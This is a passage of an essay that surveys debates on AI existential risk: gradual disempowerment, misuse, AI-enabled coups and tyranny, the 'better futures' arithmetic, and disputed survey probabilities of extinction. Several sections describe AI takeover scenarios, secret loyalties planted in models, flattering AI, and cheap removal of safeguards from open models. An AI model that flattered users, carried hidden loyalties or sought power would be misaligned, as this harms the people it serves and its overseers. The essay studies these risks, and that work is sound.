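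Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI systems will be able to own property. One of Kulveit's co-authors expected the critics' assumptions to fail first on AI rights. The critic sees no competitive pressure to let AIs own property, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. If AIs cannot own property, the argument is convincing about how most people could lose their influence, but much less clear about how everyone would.

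### Whether people would notice and resist

A slow process should also give people time to respond. The critical essay argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and that they could ask AI for help. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might be able to agree on limits. Their AI advisers, if truthful, would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control.

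However, the warning signs may be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would therefore feel safest shortly before the collapse. Wages rise at first because cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. For example, a construction company that gets free architecture and accounting from AI can pay bricklayers more, until it has robots that lay bricks.

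Truthful advice may not be enough either. As one LessWrong commenter noted, people also want to avoid unwelcome facts and keep their existing beliefs, and an AI that respects their wishes might go along with this. The critic used the same idea to make the best case for the other side. Companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and governments might favor AI that justifies their policies. Rival countries might fail to agree on limits because neither would let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise. The critic found this story more convincing than expected, but still thought it less worrying than an AI that seeks power.

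Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more generally that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers while society slides toward disaster. Historically, people have fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organizing, as Hollywood's writers were when they won limits on AI in 2023.

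Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its economy more tightly. He concludes that the future will branch rather than follow a single downward path, though he accepts that some branches could still end in disempowerment.

The complaint is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest at some length before arguing that AI policing could defeat it. But neither estimates how strong the resistance would be, and the result depends on its strength. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose each failure causes 1.1 others, so the chain never ends. If people prevent one in five of those others, r falls to 0.88 and the chain stops after about eight failures.

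The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent, because they resisted and the machines spread anyway. Later workers could still bargain for better conditions because factories needed them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that advantage. A country that restrains AI to protect its people may also fall behind countries that don't.

Jedlička's most original idea is that expecting a technological upheaval can change society before the upheaval arrives, and may even prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity." The public reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation gives the idea some support, but Coxon warned of sudden death within a few years. A slow loss of influence has no such deadline, and it may be harder to rally people against a process that is making many of them richer.

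### Attempts to measure the loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. They also suggest measuring the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would be useful, but they leave open when a loss of influence becomes critical and how to tell a harmful loss from helpful assistance. If a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis 95 percent of the time, for example, the AI may be replacing the doctor's judgment or may simply be right.

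*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one version of the process as a flowchart. AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes these steps explicit and shows where governments could intervene, but it cannot show how quickly the process would move or how likely each step is.

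*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for signs of "situational disempowerment," in which relying on AI leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. Following an AI's advice does not count by itself. The paper considers the loss of influence described by Kulveit and colleagues to be more permanent and structural, so its findings cannot show whether humanity is losing control of the economy or the state. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, in which case the first people to lose influence would lose it to other people.

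Even in the narrower field of military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It warns that human control might decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority.

### Breakdown or prosperity

Kasirzadeh's account ends in blackouts, riots and war. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with low crime, cheap goods and a booming economy that people no longer control. This difference affects how likely each is to end in extinction. A collapse that destroyed power grids would probably disable the AI systems that helped cause it, so survivors could try to rebuild. Gradual disempowerment would leave the AI systems running, and people might never get another chance to take back control.

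Some critics doubt that losing control would be so bad. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The critical essay adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could give them more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues answer that if humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends, it would lose an enormous part of its potential, even if people lived comfortably.

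The aristocrats are a weak comparison, because they lost power to other people, who could share it more widely. But the critics are right that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By that standard, a country that let AI run its courts would be safe as long as it still had human judges who could take over and a government able to order the change. If it had stopped training judges decades earlier and no person still understood its laws, it might be unable to take the courts back, even if they worked well.

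## Misuse by people and bad futures without extinction

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it. Many critics of the extinction framing worry more about malicious or careless people, who could do enormous damage with AI that works as intended. Other critics object to the framing's focus on extinction, because humanity could survive advanced AI and still end up under a permanent dictatorship, or with a future far worse than the one it could have had.

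### The argument from human frailty

Skeptics often say in the press that the real danger is human stupidity or malice. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary limits such as poor knowledge, bias, recklessness and selfishness, whether in the people who design AI, those who use it or those who regulate it. The argument goes roughly like this:

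1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have good reasons to reduce those frailties, whatever they think about existential risk.
4. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Much of this argument is sensible, because a company that tests its software properly and a regulator that resists lobbying protect people against many dangers, including some nobody has foreseen. The conclusion is weaker, because a good reason to do these things does not remove the reason to do others. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter.

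They also doubt the first premise. Several research groups could each act carefully yet publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can count failure to coordinate as a frailty, but then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the premise offers no practical guidance. Human error played a part in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, but OpenAI's staff would not have learned from advice to be more careful that hundreds of agents might join forces against another company.

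It is also unclear whether people can overcome their frailties well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Anyone who blames human weakness for the danger should not assume that people can easily correct that weakness.

### The rogue human

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's Statement on the day it was published. It argued that the Statement implied the wrong culprit, because any harm a rogue AI might do would be far more likely to come, "at a much earlier stage," from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is plausible because a person can supply much of what an AI lacks. A terrorist already has the murderous objective on RAND's list of requirements, and can work in a laboratory without deceiving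 anyone into doing the work.

But a less likely danger can matter more if it would kill far more people. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone uses AI to kill a million people, and a 1 percent chance that a rogue AI kills all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 in the first case and 80 million in the second. Lazar and colleagues have a better argument about timing. They ask why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling existing AI, and they want institutions that reduce today's risks and can adapt to new ones.

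They also inferred that most signatories of the Statement thought runaway AI was still a long way off, because otherwise, they argued, the company leaders should have shut down their data centers at once. That inference looks weaker now, because people evidently can keep building a technology they think might soon kill everyone. Hubinger, for example, still works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the risk.

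### Dangerous knowledge from aligned systems

Lazar and colleagues treat misuse as a danger that would come before superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the danger would remain after artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrived, even if every leading company learned to align its models. He thinks the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wielded it.

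He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design an extremely contagious and lethal virus. A system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases could also cause them, just as quantum mechanics led both to modern electronics and to nuclear weapons. An aligned system would refuse the request, but armies and some open-source developers would want systems that don't refuse, and they could build them with the same techniques. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an existing open model to be much more helpful for making pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

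The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why this might matter. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, some of them trained scientists. A historian quoted by Nielsen says police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, in large part because it lacked competence, which a brilliant adviser could supply. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of ending civilization, and 10,000 people have the skill to make one. If skill and intent are unrelated, the chance that anyone has both is about one in a thousand. If AI gave everyone the skill, about 800 people would have both.

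The calculation assumes that such a weapon exists. Nick Bostrom calls this the Vulnerable World hypothesis, and Nielsen calls the weapon a "recipe for ruin", meaning something cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill most people. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of one. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Scientists who had been working toward them have publicly abandoned the work because of the danger, which is some evidence that people can refrain from dangerous research.

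Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society would defend itself. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use superintelligent AI to help the police. People have dealt with thousands of technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen doubts that institutions could keep up this time, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. This example shows that experts can be surprised, but not that defenses would fail. A skeptic can point out that governments later agreed on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

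Nielsen's most controversial conclusion is that alignment research may increase the danger. One alignment technique, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market product. Its success helped start a race to build stronger systems. Nielsen may be right that alignment is not enough and that it speeds up development, but alignment would still remove one danger, since a misaligned superintelligence could also use a recipe for ruin.

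Nielsen doesn't deny that AI could go rogue, but he objects that people who find this implausible go on to dismiss the whole risk. If he is right, the misalignment and power-seeking steps of the extinction argument are unnecessary, because a person could supply the motive. His argument still doesn't fully support the claim of extinction, though, because he uses "existential risk" as shorthand that also covers catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but not everyone.

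### Coups without accomplices

Far more people want power than want human extinction. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, because AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup has always required.

Anyone who tries to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the plot has only about a 13 percent chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is about 90 percent. Replacing the other 95 with obedient machines removes most of the protection that these people provide, even if the machines work as intended.

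*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes three ways power could become concentrated. A government could train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later models that the army then adopts. Or an attacker could hack many military systems at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that hacking is especially attractive to an enemy because it can give the attacker control of a country's weapons instead of merely disabling them.

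80,000 Hours admits that these scenarios may sound far-fetched. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may be cautious about autonomous weapons. But the need for soldiers' cooperation is not always a strong check on coups even now, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

A plotter might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn on its user. Better alignment would remove that fear, so progress against rogue AI could make coups easier. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would, in turn, make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to supervise it.

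This is a good reason not to treat human misuse as a substitute for the rogue case. 80,000 Hours considers concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first. Some precautions help with both. An audit that looks for hidden goals in a model could find a goal that arose in training or one that an executive put there. Other precautions involve a tradeoff. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but may make it easier for officials to do so.

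### Lasting tyranny

AI can help rulers long before it can replace an army. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government. It finds that several features help authoritarians, including excessive reliance on automation, merging personal data in central databases, and weak oversight, and that these features don't depend on the kind of government or on especially advanced AI. Democracies can therefore build much of what a government needs for repression without intending to use it that way.

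A bad government is not in itself an existential catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must explain why the means of correcting it would fail. In the past, these means have included the deaths of dictators, strikes, rebellions and foreign invasions. 80,000 Hours suggests how AI might block all of them. An AI government could preserve a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force, as Kulveit and colleagues also expect. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships."

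These conditions are hard to meet. A regime that controlled one country would still not control the others, and an AI that faithfully served a dead ruler for centuries would require better alignment than anyone has achieved. A regime might therefore last much longer than past tyrannies and still fall, but it could do great harm to the people living under it before then. Without advanced AI, the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

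80,000 Hours also considers the more hopeful possibility that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents and could let everyone share enormous wealth. But people would depend on the ruler's kindness and have no way to compel it. If this lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even though everyone survived.

### Survival and flourishing

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally, have usually put survival first, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that survival is too narrow a goal, because humanity might survive and prosper by today's standards yet achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

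The argument defines the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability of surviving this century, and F is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. "Surviving" means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value, which includes permanent takeover by a worthless AI as well as extinction.

In MacAskill's example, which uses figures close to his own views, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and a surviving future would be worth 10 percent of the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If people instead left those threats unchanged but made the surviving future as good as possible, it would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of a surviving future from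 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would do as much good as making survival certain.

In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and it changes a great deal with the numbers:

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
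| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The ratio is above 1 only if F is lower than S. Someone who expects survivors to build a nearly ideal society should therefore care more about survival. The same is true of someone who accepts MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90 percent likely, even if they share MacAskill's low estimate of F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, so the figure of 36 should carry little weight as a measurement.

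The two numbers may also be connected. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the future is worth 19 percent of the best. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and the future is worth 1 percent. F is 10 percent on average. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, they are probably in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9 percent of the best on average.

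A future with a value of 10 percent need not be a dystopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse, who co-wrote part of the series, stresses that a future far below the best could still be wildly better than the present. The number is low because MacAskill sets such a high standard for the best future, and people who don't share his idea of that future have no reason to accept the number.

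### Futures full of suffering

Forethought's calculation assumes that F is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that humanity could easily create a future worse than none. Humanity might spread suffering wild animals to other planets, ignore the suffering of digital minds or punish wrongdoers with extreme cruelty. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risk." Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out such futures to keep their argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely or unimportant.

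Including futures worse than extinction can reverse the case for promoting survival. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a four in five chance of a future worth 0.2 and a one in five chance of a terrible one worth −1, as bad as the best future is good. The expected value of the future given survival, F, is then 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, so making survival more likely would lower the expected value of the future. If people cut the chance of the terrible future to one in ten, F would rise to 0.08 and survival would be worth promoting again. This result depends on numbers that nobody knows and on the assumption that happiness can make up for suffering. But it shows that preventing extinction is not automatically good for the future, and that preventing the worst outcomes may be more valuable than it looks in Forethought's arithmetic.

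### Whether better futures can be influenced

A large possible gain is useful only if people can achieve some of it. On MacAskill's numbers, work that closes 1 percent of the gap in survival adds 0.0002. The same amount of work on flourishing would add as much by closing only one thirty-sixth of 1 percent of the gap in flourishing. But if the effects of that work are unpredictable, people may be unable to achieve even that.

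In *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), David Manheim argues that threats such as pandemics have fairly clear remedies, whereas nobody has a direct way to control the value of the future. He thinks most attempts to steer it might help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. A commenter replied with a list of improvements that people had brought about deliberately, including the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. These are good examples of moral progress, but the people behind them were fighting for specific changes in their own time, and two centuries is a short time in which to judge effects that are supposed to last for millennia.

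Forethought agrees that this is where its case is most likely to fail. It guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. It adds that preventing AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, before researchers found ways to work on it. That is encouraging, although those researchers at least knew which outcome they were trying to prevent.

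The calculation also leaves out the value of everything that happens before 2100, so the deaths of everyone alive today would count only through their effect on later centuries. Forethought acknowledges that special obligations to people alive now generally favor work on survival. Governments have such obligations, and their citizens' wishes also favor that work. Using the US government's standard value for a statistical life, about $10 million, Forethought estimates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

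In *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes work on AI rights, the governance of space and preventing autocracy after highly capable AI arrives. Governments have the strongest reason to work on preventing autocracy, because it doesn't require them to predict the distant future. A dictatorship would harm people alive now, and Moorhouse expects the concentration of power to look bad both to people who aim for the best possible future and to those who want only steady improvement.

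## Whether probabilities of extinction can guide policy

A government choosing between work on dictatorship, engineered plagues and rogue AI would want to know how likely each is. Estimates for extinction range from a small fraction of 1 percent to MIRI's 90 percent or more, with Hubinger's 10 percent in between. Campaigners already use such figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. Neither figure is a probability that everyone dies, and whether either should influence the law depends on how people arrived at it.

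### Four routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an estimate from its parts. They ask what could save humanity from extremely powerful AI, and find four possibilities:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody builds an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
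- Oversight: some powerful AI has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Doom requires all four of these to fail. "Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, much further than most forecasters do.

The probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure. If each route has a 50 percent chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, it is 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues give names to people with different views of the four routes:

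| View | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each route is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist thinks it is, and that doom is 6,561 times as likely.

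Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to get the probability of doom below 5 percent. Even if there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus holds, powerful AI still arrives in the other 20 percent of cases. To hold the probability of doom to 5 percent, alignment and oversight must prevent doom in three-quarters of those cases, which two independent safeguards could do if each worked half the time. A person can therefore get below 5 percent without extreme confidence, but getting near 0.01 percent would require it.

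The long time frame explains much of their pessimism, because even a small yearly risk adds up over thousands of years. Someone who cares mainly about this century can accept their whole argument and still estimate a much lower probability of extinction.

### When failures come together

Each probability in the multiplication has to assume that the earlier routes have already failed. People easily forget this and get an answer that is too low, because the same facts can make several routes fail at once, as with the checkpoints. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with reckless companies and deceptive AI, or fairly safe. Each route fails 80 percent of the time in the dangerous world and 20 percent in the safe one, so its overall chance of failing is 50 percent. Multiplying the four 50 percent chances gives a 6.25 percent chance that every route fails, but the correct figure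 is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 21 percent. One failure is evidence that the world is dangerous, so the next route has a 68 percent chance of failing, and after three failures the fourth has a 79 percent chance.

Correlation changes an optimist's answer even more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a dangerous world where each route fails 55 percent of the time, and that otherwise each fails 5 percent of the time. Each route still fails only 10 percent of the time overall, but the probability of doom is now about 0.9 percent, some ninety times what it would be if the routes were independent.

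In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Vredenburgh identifies another gap. In the model, humanity is safe from AI once progress stops at a technical plateau. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse doesn't require very powerful AI, so it could happen after a plateau. If half of all futures end in a technical plateau, and 2 percent of those later collapse, that adds one percentage point to the moderate optimist's estimate of 6.25 percent.

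An average can also hide what a person believes. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent but warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs are very uncertain. For example, if each of the four routes is equally likely to have a 10 or 90 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the average chance of doom is again 6.25 percent. But there is an 11 in 16 chance that the true figure is below 1 percent, and a 1 in 16 chance that it is about 66 percent. That single bad case accounts for two thirds of the average, so research that confirmed it or ruled it out would be very valuable.

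### What researchers and forecasters say

Most published probabilities of extinction come from asking people directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading venues, and 2,778 took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, used smaller groups and gave them more time. In 2022 it held a months-long tournament in which experts debated with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the results. The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes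 that project. The institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are about catastrophe rather than extinction.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
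| 655 AI researchers | 2023 | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 concerned participants | 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 skeptics | 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
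| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | The same | 10% |

The researchers' estimates are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any AI-related cause, yet the median estimate was twice as high among researchers asked about loss of control. Different researchers answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so mentioning a mechanism probably raised the estimates.

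Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it gives little reason to trust the estimate, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same figure as the whole group.

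AI Impacts also concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how people would die. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks the answers are still useful because they refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do refute it. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon."

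The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees gave an average of 50.5 percent on a similar question, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models. Their agreement is not independent evidence, because they learned from what people write.

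More time and argument did not resolve the disagreement. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, and the two sides' estimates in the 2023 project still differed by a factor of more than 160. 80,000 Hours reports that both groups in the tournament thought powerful AI likely. The disagreement was smaller for forecasts over longer periods, and even skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe than about whether it ever could.

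Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. On average, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, were further off. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' confidence that there is plenty of time, but it is much weaker evidence about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

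### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

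Forecasters can sometimes use a tested theory to estimate the probability of an event that has no past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending civilization, though nobody has seen this happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones are. AI has no such theory, because the unknowns are about technology and government instead of physics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

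A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1 percent, which overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so the second could keep an excellent record for life.

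Their objection also applies to the survival stories. The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows how to measure the four probabilities being multiplied. Splitting one guess into four helps people see where they disagree and can expose contradictions, but all four numbers are still guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions on what people may build must be legitimate. A government owes the people it restricts reasons they could be expected to accept, and a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions.

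Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position is forecasting anyway. Hickman works at the forecasting website Metaculus, and so has a professional interest in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible," but different readers will take "negligible" to mean very different probabilities. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By February 11 they gave it 70 percent, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. That is a good record for one question, but wars have many precedents, and the answer came within weeks.

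Hickman's better point is that stating probabilities as numbers exposes a person's reasoning. She imagines a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million. The skeptic also sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original estimate. Hickman doesn't notice the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the skeptic had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely."

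Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, is harder to defend than their criticism. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

### A low bar for large losses

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from the same uncertainty but argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives."

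Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on risk.

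Price admits that the shuttle engineers knew their subject far better than anyone knows the future of AI, since they had helped design the system. But he says they had no large trials to rely on either, and managers still had to decide. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough judgments.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so by this reasoning preventing it deserves some effort.

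The worry is that this would justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. However little you believe him, he can promise more lives until the expected value favors handing it over. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in counting everyone who might ever live, because extinction then becomes so bad that nothing else matters. Price answers that the chances people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny," but this relies on the estimates Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

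A firmer reply is to count only people alive now. The most that could be lost is then about eight billion lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. This blocks the Pascal's mugging argument, but it also gives up the longtermist case for putting survival first.

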